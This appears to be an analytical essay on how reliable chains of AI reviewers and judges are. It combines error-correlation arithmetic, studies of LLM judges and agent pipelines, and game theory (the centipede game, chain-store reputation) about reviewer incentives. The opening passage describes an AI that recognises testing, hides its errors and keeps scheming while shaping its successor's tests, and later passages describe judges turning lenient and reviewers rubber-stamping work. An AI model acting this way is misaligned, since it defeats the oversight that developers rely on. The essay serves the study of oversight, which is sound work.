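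One reply is that people often trust work they can't check. Scientists rely on colleagues' experiments that they will never repeat, because those colleagues behave predictably and others can find and correct their mistakes. On this view, developers need to be able to find and correct the first system's errors, but they don't need proof that it is aligned. But a system that recognises when it is being tested can hide those errors. If developers discover that it is scheming and train it to stop, they may not be able to tell whether the training removed the scheming or only the signs of it.

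A bad election forecast made in August can eventually be checked against the result, which can at least help correct the next series of forecasts. But an untrustworthy first system in a succession of AI systems helps choose both its successor and the tests its successor must pass, and people may never find out that it was untrustworthy.

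## The view that a chain is a series of fallible filters

Engineers often estimate how reliable a chain of reviewers is without considering the reviewers' incentives. They treat each reviewer as a noisy instrument, like a smoke detector that misses some fires and sometimes goes off when there is no fire. The estimate then depends on how often each reviewer errs and whether the reviewers tend to err on the same cases.

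### Two ways for errors to combine

Li, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework*, give the basic arithmetic. In their example, three AI judges examine a hospital discharge summary in turn, one for factual accuracy, one for medication safety and one for clarity. Each errs on 15 per cent of summaries, independently of the others. All three are right with probability 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.61, so at least one errs with probability 0.39. For k judges with an error rate of p, the probability is

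1 − (1 − p)^k,

which reaches 0.56 with five judges. (The 15 per cent is only a plausible figure. None of the 49 studies that Li and colleagues reviewed had measured how errors build up along a chain.)

This formula applies when an error at any stage spoils the output. The three judges look for different things, so none of them can make up for another's mistake. But if three reviewers all look for the same flaw, it gets through only when all three miss it. If each misses it 15 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the flaw gets through about 0.3 per cent of the time (0.15 × 0.15 × 0.15).

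Correlation between the errors has opposite effects in the two cases.

| | Independent errors | Errors always on the same cases |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of three errs | 39% | 15% |
| All three err | 0.3% | 15% |

Li and colleagues mistakenly write that correlation raises the 39 per cent figure. Their own formula lowers it to about 19 per cent at the correlation of 0.6 that they assume.

If a code change needs every reviewer's approval, a flawed change gets through only when all the reviewers miss the flaw, but a sound change is blocked if any of them raises a false alarm. Three independent reviewers who make each kind of error 15 per cent of the time would let through 0.3 per cent of flawed changes and block 39 per cent of sound ones.

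### Errors that survive the early checks

Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, works out what happens to the 0.3 per cent when errors are partly correlated. In Han's model, a piece of work goes through k checks, and the chain accepts it only if every check does. In the simplest version, checks never reject sound work. Some errors are easy to spot, while others would slip past almost any check of the same kind, so each error has its own probability α of passing a check. It passes all k checks with probability α^k. If p0 is the initial share of sound work, and m_k is the average of α^k over all errors, then the share of accepted work that is sound is

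r_k = p0 / (p0 + (1 − p0) × m_k).

Han compares this with the usual assumption of independence, under which every error has the same α. In the example below, half the work is sound at the start, a check misses 30 per cent of errors on average, and two checks' verdicts on the same error have a correlation of 0.3.

| Number of checks | Sound share, assuming independence | Actual sound share | Errors reaching the last check that it misses |
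|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9% | 76.9% | 30% |
| 2 | 91.7% | 86.7% | 51% |
| 3 | 97.4% | 91.3% | 62% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 95.3% | 74% |
| 10 | 99.9994% | 98.2% | 86% |

The tenth check is just as good as the first, but it misses a much larger share of the errors that reach it because the earlier checks have already removed most of the easy ones. An operator who assumed that the checks fail independently would expect about six flawed pieces per million the chain accepts, but the real number is about 18,000.

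If the checks fail independently, each extra check cuts the remaining errors to 30 per cent of what they were. With this much correlation, a similar cut eventually takes two checks.

### A ceiling on reliability

Some errors may get past every check in the chain, however many there are. Let 1 − π be the share of errors for which this is true. As the operator adds checks, the chance of passing all of them falls towards zero for the other errors, but it stays at 1 for these. The average m_k therefore falls towards 1 − π and never goes below it. Substituting 1 − π for m_k gives the highest reliability the chain can approach,

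p0 / (p0 + (1 − p0)(1 − π)).

Suppose that 800 of 1,000 code changes are sound, and that 10 per cent of the flawed ones have errors that no check can catch, so p0 is 0.8 and 1 − π is 0.1. Of the 200 flawed changes, 20 will always get through, so even an endless chain accepts 800 sound changes and 20 flawed ones. Its reliability can't exceed 800/820, or 97.6 per cent.

A short chain achieves most of the improvement that a longer one could. If each check independently catches 70 per cent of the catchable errors, the sound share is 91.5 per cent after one check and 97.0 per cent after three. All later checks together add only about 0.6 of a percentage point. Halving the blind spot would raise the ceiling to 98.8 per cent, so Han advises operators to look for checks that fail in different ways, such as a model from another family or a tool that runs the code.

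Extra checks can do harm when they also reject sound work. In another of Han's examples, a check accepts 67 per cent of sound work and 30 per cent of flawed work on average. If there are equal amounts of each at the start, the sound share of accepted work peaks at 78.7 per cent after five checks and falls to 62.3 per cent after twenty. By then only about 1 per cent of the sound work still passes, and the errors that nearly always pass make up a growing share of what remains.

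An operator can estimate the correlation by running a check twice on the same known errors. If each run misses 30 per cent of the errors and the misses are independent, 9 per cent should escape both runs. If 15 per cent escape both, the correlation is (0.15 − 0.09)/(0.3 × 0.7), or about 0.29. The operator should use errors that the writer model really made, because a check that is good at finding invented bugs may be poor at finding the writer's own.

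The ceiling is much harder to estimate. Han simulated one set of errors in which a tenth always passed, with a ceiling of 91 per cent, and another in which that tenth passed 97 per cent of the time, with a ceiling of 100 per cent. Han could hardly distinguish the two sets with five verdicts per error, and needed about 50 to separate them clearly. Han has so far tested these methods only on simulated data.

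### How often AI evaluators err together

Measurements on real models suggest that shared blind spots are large. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. A standard formula then gives the number of independent votes that the panel is worth,

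9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18.

All nine models were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, compared with the predicted 99.99 per cent. The panel's majority verdict was right on 72.0 per cent of items, and the best single model was right on 71.8 per cent.

Kohli's models voted in parallel, but shared errors would matter just as much in a chain. A typical model got about 325 items wrong, so all nine models shared roughly one in six of its errors. Some of these may have been reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences that most people read differently. But Kohli measured the items' difficulty by how much people disagreed about them, and found that it explained only a small part of the panel's shortfall. Using a different company's model therefore helps less than an operator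 might hope. Even verifiers with separate blind spots may leave many errors. In a simulation in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026), replacing one verifier with four of this kind reduced the final error rate from 25 to 14 per cent but required four times as many calls.

Checking one's own work is an extreme case of a shared blind spot. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) tested ten AI agents that work through the command line. The agents checked their finished work 99.5 per cent of the time. When a check reported an error, it was right 93 per cent of the time, but when it reported none, the work was correct only about 52 per cent of the time. The agents also repaired only half of the errors they correctly detected, so a chain can fail even when a filter catches the error.

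### A wrong figure on its way down a chain

In the calculations so far, every stage examines the same thing, but in many chains each stage rewrites what it receives. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) tested how this affects errors in a chain of four GPT-4o-mini agents. A researcher extracted figures from company filings, an analyst calculated changes and ratios, a writer turned these into a report, and a reviewer checked the report for consistency. Each agent after the first saw only the previous agent's text.

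Singh and Pawar changed 346 figures in the researcher's output across 140 questions, shifting amounts by 15 to 40 per cent and percentages by 3 to 12 points. In their example, a false figure for Boeing's costs leads the analyst to calculate a rise of 8.3 per cent, which the writer attributes to supply chain problems. The reviewer, who has no filings to consult, then approves the report.

To detect the errors after each stage, GPT-4o looked for suspicious claims without seeing the filings, and a simple program compared the figures with the correct ones.

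| Output examined | Errors GPT-4o found | Errors the program found |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher's | 72% | 92% |
| Analyst's | 60% | 73% |
| Writer's | 53% | 65% |
| Reviewer's | 51% | 67% |

At the end, 23.7 per cent of the errors could not be found by either method. More capable models would find more errors, and the best of five models that Singh and Pawar tried on the researcher's output found 87 per cent. But even a better detector has less evidence of an error once the original figure has become part of a calculation or an explanation.

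A second experiment used a chain of Gemini 2.5 Flash agents and varied where the comparison program ran. Without the program, 60.7 per cent of the wrong figures remained in the final report. Running it only at the end left 58.4 per cent, while running it after each of the first three agents left 16.2 per cent.

The gap exaggerates the importance of timing, because there was no later agent to correct the errors that the end check flagged. The program found two thirds of the errors in the final reports of the first experiment, so an end check that could send work back would probably do much better than 58.4 per cent.

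The three early checks also behaved much as Han's theory predicts for filters that share blind spots. The first caught 75.4 per cent of the errors, and all three together caught 76.9. Multiplying their separate miss rates, as if they were independent, gives only 11 per cent of errors that escape all three, but 23 per cent did. (Some wrong figures dropped out of the text before the later checks could find them, which may explain part of the difference.)

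Errors do not always persist through a chain. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 250 chains of three agents, using GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3-70B. Each agent saw the original question and every earlier answer, then wrote its own version. The average score for unsupported claims, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last. Factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769, so the revisions seem to have removed or blurred some correct material. These agents could consult the question and the earlier answers, whereas Singh and Pawar's reviewer had only the finished report.

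But agents with access to evidence of a mistake may still not act on it. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had Claude read the records of 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. The original mistake typically came less than a fifth of the way through a run. In 72 per cent of the runs, the record contained evidence against the mistake before the run failed, and in 88 per cent of those no agent acted on it. Because the sample contains only failed runs, it can't show how often agents use such evidence overall.

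### Corrections that arrive late

A check can also cause trouble if it responds to an error that has since changed. Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, models a group of agents whose beliefs a verifier keeps pushing towards the truth, using information that is δ rounds old. In the simplest version,

next error = current error − β × (error δ rounds ago),

where β is the strength of the correction. The error dies out only if β is below 2 sin(π/(4δ + 2)). This limit is 2 with no delay, 0.618 with a delay of two rounds and 0.285 with a delay of five.

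Suppose β is 0.5 and the error starts at 10. With no delay, the error shrinks to 5, 2.5 and then 1.25. With a delay of five rounds, it reaches zero after two rounds, but the verifier keeps correcting for the original 10. The error reaches −22.5 after seven rounds, and the swings then grow.

Itkin tested this with AI agents estimating the answers to eight numerical questions. A separate program calculated each correction from the true answer, and the agents were prompted to follow it. With β at 0.5, Qwen3.6-35B's estimates varied almost five times as much with a delay of five rounds as with none. The estimates fell both above and below the true answer in 96 per cent of the delayed runs and in none of the runs without a delay. Variability clearly increased in five of the six models tested.

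The experiment imposed the correction rule, so it shows that agents can transmit a delayed correction, but not that ordinary reviewers correct one another this way. In a larger study, Itkin used 400 factual questions and an AI verifier with evidence to consult. The results could not settle whether delay made the errors more or less variable, mainly because the agents often declined to answer. An operator who adjusts a reviewer's instructions every week in response to month-old mistakes has some reason to make small adjustments, but so far that reason is mostly theoretical.

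### What filters explain without game theory

Much of this evidence can be explained without assuming anything about the evaluators' incentives. Singh and Pawar's reviewer approved false figures because it had no filings to compare them with, and a larger reward for accuracy would not have given it those filings. Kohli's nine models made the same mistakes without coordinating.

The filter view can also predict how a whole system will respond to an error. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran the same questions with and without an error in an agent's input and measured how much its output changed. They fitted a simple response rule to each agent, then combined the rules in the order the agents passed on their work. Across six kinds of workflow and three Qwen models, the predicted effects on the final output had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with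 the measured effects, compared with 0.47 for a direct regression. The method doesn't refer to incentives, but the study didn't vary the agents' incentives, so the result can't show whether the fitted rules would hold if those changed.

The formula for the ceiling also covers the three reviewers who say "sound" without checking. Their blind spot is 100 per cent, so 1 − π is 1 and the ceiling equals p0, the 50 per cent of work that was initially sound. But an engineer would have to observe that the reviewers don't check before entering that number, whereas backward induction predicts from their pay that they won't.

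The most direct evidence against the filter view would be an evaluator that makes different errors on the same work, with the same information, when only its incentives change. *Context Over Content* (2026) provides some evidence of this. Its AI judges became more lenient when the prompt mentioned consequences for the model under review. An engineer could respond by measuring the error rate again under each set of incentives. That would keep the arithmetic valid, but the engineer would then need a theory of incentives to know when an old measurement no longer applies.

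## Whether backward induction is the right prediction for rational evaluators

Backward induction is an obvious theory for that engineer to try, since most of the unravelling results rely on it. But it requires every evaluator to expect later evaluators to reason soundly. An evaluator could doubt this even if everyone's incentives were common knowledge. Game theorists have argued since the 1980s, mostly about one small game, over whether such doubts can be rational.

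### A pot that keeps growing

The economist Robert Rosenthal introduced the centipede game in 1981. Two players, Ann and Bob, take turns. Each can take the larger share of a pot of money, which ends the game, or pass, which doubles the pot. A four-move version has these payoffs in dollars.

| How the game ends | Ann gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|
| Ann takes at move 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Bob takes at move 2 | 2 | 8 |
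| Ann takes at move 3 | 16 | 4 |
| Bob takes at move 4 | 8 | 32 |
| Nobody takes | 64 | 16 |

At move 4, Bob gets $32 by taking and $16 by passing, so he takes. Ann foresees this at move 3, where she gets $16 by taking and only $8 by passing, so she takes. By the same reasoning, Bob takes at move 2 to get $8 instead of $4, and Ann takes at move 1 to get $4 instead of $2. The game ends there, and the two leave with a total of $5 when they could have shared $80. An honest check in a chain of reviewers can resemble a pass, because it may be worthwhile only if the next reviewer also checks honestly.

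### What Aumann proved

Aumann (1995), in *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality*, proved that players reach the backward induction outcome if their rationality is common knowledge. The theorem applies to finite games in which everyone sees all earlier moves and no player is indifferent between any two endings.

The proof depends on exact definitions, which Apt and Simon lay out. A state is a complete description of what every player plans to do at every move. Players can't always tell which state is the real one, and they know a fact only if it holds in every state they can't rule out. A player is irrational if, at any of their moves, they know of another plan that would earn them more from that point on. Let CKR be the set of states in which it is common knowledge that everyone is rational, and let I be the set in which everyone plans to make the backward-induction moves.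 The theorem is then

CKR ⊆ I,

which means that every state in CKR is also in I.

To see why, consider any state in CKR. Bob is rational, so he plans to take at move 4. Ann knows he is rational, so she knows she would get 16 by taking at move 3 and 8 by passing, and she plans to take. Bob knows she has worked this out, so he plans to take at move 2. Ann knows this too, so she plans to take at move 1. Common knowledge allows as many of these steps as a longer game needs.

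Rationality here requires a sensible plan for every move, including those the players know they will never reach. Ann must have such a plan for move 3 even though she is about to end the game at move 1. Critics of the theorem have focused on this requirement.

### When a player does something unexpected

Binmore's *Backward Induction and Common Knowledge* objects to any analysis that leaves out irrational behaviour. Ann takes at move 1 because of what she thinks would happen if she passed. But according to the theorem, a rational Ann never passes, so passing would give Bob evidence that she was irrational, and he would be foolish to ignore it when planning his own move. *King of the Hill* (Dufwenberg and Van Essen, 2016) recounts that Kaushik Basu and Philip Reny had raised a similar objection in the mid-1980s.

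Bob doesn't need to doubt Ann very much. If he passes at move 2, he gets 4 if she takes at move 3, and 32 if she passes again and he takes at move 4. If r is the probability that she passes again, he does better by passing when

4(1 − r) + 32r > 8,

which means that r is above 1/7. After seeing one unexpected pass, Bob could reasonably think that another is at least that likely. And if Ann can foresee this, she should pass at move 1, let Bob pass, and take 16 at move 3. The prediction that rational players take at once would then have defeated itself.

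Binmore also draws attention to Nash equilibria in which Ann takes at once but would do just as well by passing. Suppose Bob would pass at move 2 one time in seven. Ann would then earn 2 × 6/7 + 16 × 1/7 = 4 on average by passing, which is exactly what she gets by taking. Bob loses nothing by having this plan, since Ann never gives him the chance to carry it out. (Binmore's own example has three moves and a probability of one third.)

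In *On the Centipede Game*, Aumann (1998) replies that the criticism is unsound, and that in this game he can avoid the issue anyway with a new proof that doesn't require anyone to consider what would happen after a surprise. The proof requires only common knowledge, at the start, that the players will act rationally at the moves they actually reach. Suppose that under this assumption the game could reach move 3 but go no further. Bob would know at move 2 that Ann was about to take, which would leave him with 4 when he could get 8 by taking first. Passing would be irrational at a move he had actually reached, which the assumption rules out. The same argument works for any stopping point after move 1, so the game has to end at move 1.

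Binmore accepts that Aumann's 1995 conclusion follows from its premises, but doubts that the premises capture what matters. Much of the difficulty comes from Aumann's use of "knowledge", which in his model cannot be false. If Bob knows that Ann will take, she does take, and he never has to cope with a surprise. A real player can at best be very confident. As Asheim (1999) notes, the economist Elchanan Ben-Porath reached the opposite conclusion to Aumann's. According to *Backward Induction* (2006), one reason is that Ben-Porath's players have certainty, meaning a belief with probability 1, rather than knowledge. Another is that Ben-Porath assumes rationality only at the start of the game, not after a surprise.

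The philosopher Robert Stalnaker also built a model in which rationality is common knowledge and backward induction fails. Apt and Simon explain how Joseph Halpern reconciled this model with Aumann's theorem. Halpern added a rule that selects, for each move the players don't expect to reach, the most similar state in which they do reach it. Bob may have different beliefs about Ann in that state, which may give him good reason to pass.

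Defenders and critics of backward induction both have valid proofs, so an operator has to ask which assumptions fit its evaluators. An AI reviewer's beliefs about the other reviewers could be wrong, which favours the critics. But their objection applies only if a reviewer can see something surprising and the surprise changes what it expects from later reviewers.

### How much each evaluator has to know

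Common knowledge has endless layers, and no reviewer could check them all. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri argued in *Backward Induction without Common Knowledge* (1989) that backward induction requires much less. In *Supplement to Common Knowledge*, Vanderschraaf and Sillari prove a version from her later work that has two conditions. First, every player must be rational, know this, and know the game. Second, at every move, the player moving must know what the next player will know.

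In the four-move game, Bob only has to compare 32 with 16 at move 4. At move 3, Ann has to know that Bob can do this. At move 2, Bob has to know that Ann knows it, and at move 1, Ann has to know that Bob knows that. Three layers of knowledge are therefore enough for four moves, and all of them concern later moves.

With limited knowledge, Bob can also explain a surprising pass by Ann at move 1. He can suppose that she lost track of what he knows about what she knows. He can still expect her to take at move 3, because she needs only one layer of knowledge there. Under common knowledge, he can't explain her pass this way, because she could not have lost track.

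The three reviewers paid for agreement need to know even less about each other, since reviewer 1 only has to know that reviewer 2 knows that reviewer 3 won't check. None of them sees an earlier report, so no report can surprise them. Binmore's objection therefore does not affect the prediction that all three will rubber-stamp.

In a long chain, however, even limited knowledge is a demanding assumption. In the example of monitors who can sell their silence, rewards reached their cap after about 114 stages. For honest work to unravel from there by reasoning alone, monitor 1 would need more than a hundred layers of knowledge about what later monitors know.

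### Unrelated evaluators and copies of one model

In many chains, evaluators see what earlier ones did. A surprise at move 1 matters in the centipede game because Ann moves again at move 3. Dufwenberg and Van Essen point out that this objection to backward induction doesn't apply if every player moves only once, since a player who has already moved can't surprise the others again.

Arieli and Aumann (2015) prove in *The logic of backward induction* that, when each player in a game of this kind moves just once, the outcomes consistent with common strong belief in rationality are exactly the backward-induction outcomes. Roughly, this assumption means that players keep believing the others are rational as long as what they have seen allows it, and everyone expects this of everyone else. The result extends to players who move several times if a separate agent makes each of a player's moves and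 these agents act independently, so that one move reveals nothing about the next.

A chain of AI evaluators may fail this test of independence even if each evaluator moves only once. Suppose four evaluators play the four-move game, with evaluators 1 and 3 receiving Ann's payoffs and evaluators 2 and 4 receiving Bob's. Evaluator 2 believes that 90 per cent of models reason backwards and pass only by accident, 2 per cent of the time, and that the other 10 per cent always pass. It therefore gives evaluator 3 a 12 per cent chance of passing before it sees evaluator 1 pass.

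If evaluators 1 and 3 are unrelated models, the chance that evaluator 3 will pass stays at 12 per cent. Evaluator 2 would earn 7.3 on average by passing, so it takes the 8. If evaluators 1 and 3 are copies of one model, that model is now probably one that always passes, and the chance that evaluator 3 will pass rises to 85 per cent. Evaluator 2 would then earn 27.8 on average by passing, so it passes, even though the payoffs and the surprise are the same as in the first case.

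A surprise can also damage a chain that would otherwise work. Suppose a known outcome determines reviewer 3's pay, so all three reviewers do best by checking. Reviewer 2 then sees in a log that reviewer 1 approved the work without opening it. As before, reviewer 2 should check only if it thinks reviewer 3 is more than 75% likely to check. Reviewer 2 may be as confident as before if reviewer 3 is an unrelated model, but its confidence could easily fall below 75% if reviewer 3 is a copy of reviewer 1. In that case, reviewer 2 would rubber-stamp the work even though the operator had set everyone's pay correctly.

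When every stage runs the same model, a reviewer can also predict what later stages will do by considering what it would do in their place. Using models from different companies makes the stages' behavior less correlated but probably doesn't remove the correlation, since the nine models in Kohli's study tended to misjudge the same sentences. An operator could prevent surprises altogether by hiding earlier reports. That is possible when several reviewers read the same code, but an auditor has to see a review to judge it.

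### How people play the centipede game

In *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game*, McKelvey and Palfrey (1992) had people play the game for small sums. According to Caltech's magazine, the first player could take 40 cents, and if she passed, the second could take 80 cents and leave her 20. These amounts are a tenth of those in the table above. First movers generally passed, and players became more likely to take as the pot grew. McKelvey and Palfrey could explain this by assuming that players saw a small chance that their opponent was an altruist, which gives a selfish player reason to pass early and take later. This explanation relies on doubts about each other's payoffs, so even players who reasoned perfectly could behave this way.

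If players depart from backward induction because they reason poorly, expert chess players should follow it more closely, because they practise looking ahead. In *Field Centipedes*, Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2009) had highly ranked chess players play a six-move version, which started with the same $4 and $1 and rose to $256 and $64 if nobody took. The first player took at once in 69 per cent of games. Causal Methods' *Are Chess Players More Rational than the Rest of the Population?* (2020) analyses their data, which cover 211 games. All 26 Grandmasters who moved first took at once, as did 22 of the 29 International Masters, who hold the next title down, but only 7.5 per cent of students did.

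Palacios-Huerta and Volij also varied the opponent in a laboratory experiment with ten repetitions. The backward-induction outcome was ten times as common when students faced chess players as when they faced one another. Facing a chess player doesn't make a student better at logic, so the result suggests that people's play depends on how rational they think their opponent is, which is consistent with Aumann's theorem. But the students could also have learned from the chess players' moves over the ten games.

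*Checkmate* (Levitt, List and Sadoff, 2009) repeated the tournament experiment with 206 chess players in the United States, using the same payoffs, and found almost the opposite. Only 3.9 per cent of first movers took at once, close to the roughly 5 per cent in McKelvey and Palfrey's experiment. None of the 16 Grandmasters who moved first took at once.

The same players also played Race to 100, which tests backward reasoning more directly. Two players take turns adding a number to a running total, and whoever reaches exactly 100 wins. If they may add any number from 1 to 9, the second player can always win by bringing the total to 10, then 20, and so on, whatever the opponent does or believes. In 57 per cent of pairs, a player found this solution at the first opportunity. When players could add any number from 1 to 10, which changes the winning totals to 1, 12, 23 and so on to 89, a player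 did so in only 13 per cent of pairs. Of the fifteen people who played both versions without a mistake, ten moved first in the centipede game, and none of those ten took on the first move.

An inability to reason backwards can't explain those ten passes, or why 37 per cent of the players who reached the sixth and last move of the centipede game passed there, giving up $64 when there was no later move to predict. Levitt and colleagues suggest that such players wanted to reward a generous opponent, among other possible motives. They also note that cooperation is common in tournament chess, where players sometimes agree in advance on a draw or on how to split the prize money. One Grandmaster explained his choice: "But this man is my friend. I can trust him. I will continue."

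Passing was also the more profitable choice. With these payoffs, a first mover should pass if the opponent has more than a one in seven chance of passing at move 2. In the American experiment, about nine in ten opponents passed at that point, and first movers who passed earned $44.85 on average, compared with the $4 they could have taken at move 1.

It isn't clear why the two groups of chess players behaved so differently. Palacios-Huerta and Volij's players knew that they were facing another chess player, whereas Levitt and colleagues told theirs nothing about the opponent, although most probably guessed. Perhaps the two groups expected different things of their opponents. Even in Palacios-Huerta and Volij's tournaments, taking at once may not have been the best reply to how others actually played. Eleven International Masters and Federation Masters (the title below International Master)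 passed at move 1, and three of their opponents then passed as well. These players earned an average of $5.82, more than the $4 from taking at once, though 11 games are too few to settle the question.

### What players believe after a surprise

In *Belief and Higher-Order Belief in the Centipede Games*, Wang (2015) measured players' expectations directly. In the experiment, 120 students played 15 rounds of a three-move game, with a new opponent each time. First movers predicted what the second mover would do. Second movers estimated how likely the first mover was to have each combination of plan and prediction, and estimated this again if the first mover passed. Half the students played a version in which the pot grew, and half played one in which it stayed the same size.

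Most players chose well given what they said they believed. Neither first movers nor second movers did so significantly less than 80 per cent of the time. They were less sure that their opponents were rational. Second movers became more confident of this over the 15 rounds when the pot stayed the same size, but not when it grew. After an unexpected pass, second movers rarely believed both that the first mover was rational and that the first mover considered them rational.

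This is good evidence for Binmore's claim about how people respond to surprises. Wang's own explanation for the difference between the two games again involves payoffs, because some players may care about the total that both receive. If so, passing may be rational, and the second mover may have misjudged the first mover's aims rather than found a mistake.

### When nobody moves twice

Dufwenberg and Van Essen designed an experiment in which surprises shouldn't matter. Players stand in a line, and each in turn decides whether to charge a hill. A player who charges becomes king and dethrones any earlier king, while a player who stays idle ends the game. The king at the end gets $8, a dethroned king gets nothing, and everyone else gets $4.

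The last player should always charge, so with two players, the first should stay idle. With three, the first can safely charge because the second will stay idle for fear of the third. Each player moves only once, and following backward induction is the best choice as long as the next player is at least 50 per cent likely to follow it too.

The participants were undergraduates, who wrote down what they would do in each position. The table shows how many gave the full backward-induction plan.

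| Players in the line | No practice | After playing the two-player game |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87% | – |
| 3 | 24% | 59% |
| 4 | 19% | 43% |

The groups were small, with 17 to 38 people each. In the longer games without practice, the most common plan was to charge only in last place, which avoids any risk of losing the throne. Surprise can't explain these results, and the students had little opportunity for generosity or cooperation. Either they couldn't reason back more than a step or two, or they doubted that the others could. If a chain of evaluators reasoned like these students, backward induction would predict the last two stages fairly well but the earlier stages poorly.

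However, practice more than doubled the success rate in both longer games. A chain can also unravel through experience, as each evaluator adapts to what the next one does, without any of them needing to think more than one stage ahead. This could happen with AI reviewers that an operator retrains on the results of thousands of jobs, even if they are poor at reasoning about one another.

The human evidence for such learning is mixed. *On Replication and Perturbation of the McKelvey and Palfrey Centipede Game Experiment* (2015) reports that, over ten rounds, play moved towards the backward-induction outcome somewhat faster than in the original experiment. In Palacios-Huerta and Volij's laboratory experiment, chess players playing one another quickly learned to end the game at the first move, while students playing other students still departed from the prediction after ten games.

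## How small doubts about incentives change the prediction

McKelvey and Palfrey draw on models of players who reason well but are slightly unsure of one another's payoffs to explain early passes in the centipede game. In these models, a one-in-a-thousand doubt can overturn the backward-induction prediction. Such a doubt can lead a careless reviewer to check strictly, but also honest people to lie.

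### A reviewer with a reputation to protect

The research began with a story about a chain that has a shop in each of several towns. In one town after another, a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop, and the chain can respond with a price war or share the market. A price war costs more than sharing, so it makes sense only if it deters later rivals. The last town has no later rivals, so the chain shares there. The last rival knows this and enters whatever happened before, so a price war in the second-to-last town would deter nobody either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town in turn, so the chain never fights. Most people would expect it to fight at least the early rivals. Selten (1974), in *The Chain Store Paradox*, called this a "disturbing disagreement" between plausible behaviour and game theory.

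A reviewer can be in the same position as the chain. Suppose ten coding agents take turns submitting one change each to the same reviewer. Each agent either writes tests for its change or skips them, and the reviewer can see which it did. A tested change is easy to review and earns the reviewer 2. If the change is untested, the reviewer can approve it and earn 0, or examine it thoroughly, send it back and lose 1. An agent earns 0 if it writes tests. If it skips them, it gains 1/2 when the reviewer approves the change and loses 1/2 when the reviewer sends it back. By Selten's argument, all ten agents skip the tests and the reviewer approves every change.

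*Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) added a small probability that the chain is a tough type that prefers to fight. The equivalent here is a probability p that the reviewer is an honest type, which examines every untested change however much time or effort that takes. Everyone can see the reviewer's earlier decisions.

Only an honest reviewer would penalize the last submitter for skipping the tests, because an ordinary reviewer has no one left to impress. Skipping them gives the submitter an average payoff of (1 − p)/2 − p/2 = 1/2 − p, so it writes the tests only if p is above 1/2.

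In the second-to-last round, an ordinary reviewer may gain by examining an untested change to appear honest. If p is below 1/2, it does this only some of the time in equilibrium. If it always did, the last submitter would learn nothing from an examination. If it never did, a single examination would convince the last submitter that the reviewer was honest, so an ordinary reviewer could give up 1 now to gain 2 in the next round. It therefore examines untested changes just often enough that an examination raises the last submitter's belief that it is honest to exactly 1/2. By Bayes' rule, the total probability of an examination, counting both types of reviewer, is then 2p. The second-to-last submitter writes tests if 2p is above 1/2, so its threshold for p is 1/4.

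Each additional round halves the threshold again. If b is the gain from an untested change that gets through and 1 − b is the loss from one that doesn't, the next submitter writes tests when p is above

b^n,

where n is the number of submitters left. With b = 1/2 and ten submitters left, the threshold is 1/1024. A belief of one in a thousand is just high enough, although the submitter is almost certain that the reviewer is ordinary, because an ordinary reviewer would examine the change to protect its reputation.

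With ten submitters, that belief deters only the first, since the threshold for the second is 1/512. With a hundred submitters, it deters the first 91. A belief of one in ten deters the first seven of ten submitters, and an ordinary reviewer then expects to earn 14 in total instead of 0.

Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, reached the same conclusion with rivals that differ in how much they could earn elsewhere. They also calculated a limit on how many rivals would ever challenge a firm that always fights, no matter how many it faces in turn. If every rival can earn at least three quarters as much elsewhere as it would by sharing the market, the limit is four challenges when the doubt is about one in a thousand, nine when it is one in a million, and fourteen when it is one in a billion.

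### When everybody knows that the reviewer is ordinary

Milgrom and Roberts also give an example in which the firm deters a rival even though every player knows that the firm has no taste for fighting. The code review version of this example has two submitters and three equally likely situations.

| Situation | The reviewer is | What the second submitter knows |
|---|---|---|
| A | Honest | It can't tell A from B |
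| B | Ordinary | It can't tell A from B |
| C | Ordinary | It knows that the reviewer is ordinary |

The first submitter always knows which situation they are in. The reviewer knows its own type, but an ordinary reviewer can't tell B from C. In this example, the reviewer loses 0.2 by examining a change and gains 1 from a tested change. A submitter gets 0.8 for writing tests, 1 for an untested change that gets through and 0 for one that doesn't.

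In situation C, everyone knows that the reviewer is ordinary. But the reviewer thinks there is an even chance that it is in situation B, where the second submitter is still unsure. If it approves an untested change from the first submitter, it reveals that it is ordinary and earns nothing from the second. Examining the change lowers its payoff by 0.2, but in situation B the second submitter still thinks the reviewer is as likely to be honest as ordinary. Skipping the tests would then earn the second submitter only 0.5 on average, so it writes them. The examination therefore earns the reviewer 0.5 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.3 on average. The first submitter can work this out, so it writes tests even though it knows the reviewer is ordinary.

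Selten's argument therefore holds only if the reviewer's payoffs are common knowledge. Kreps and Wilson call this a very strong assumption for any real application.

### Why a reputation needs a lasting identity

Submitters can learn from past verdicts only if they can tell that the same reviewer gave them. Milgrom and Roberts expect reputations to form wherever people are unsure of one another's motives and can observe repeated dealings, and they list auditing as an example. A language model can develop a reputation without remembering its earlier reviews, as long as the submitters can see the record.

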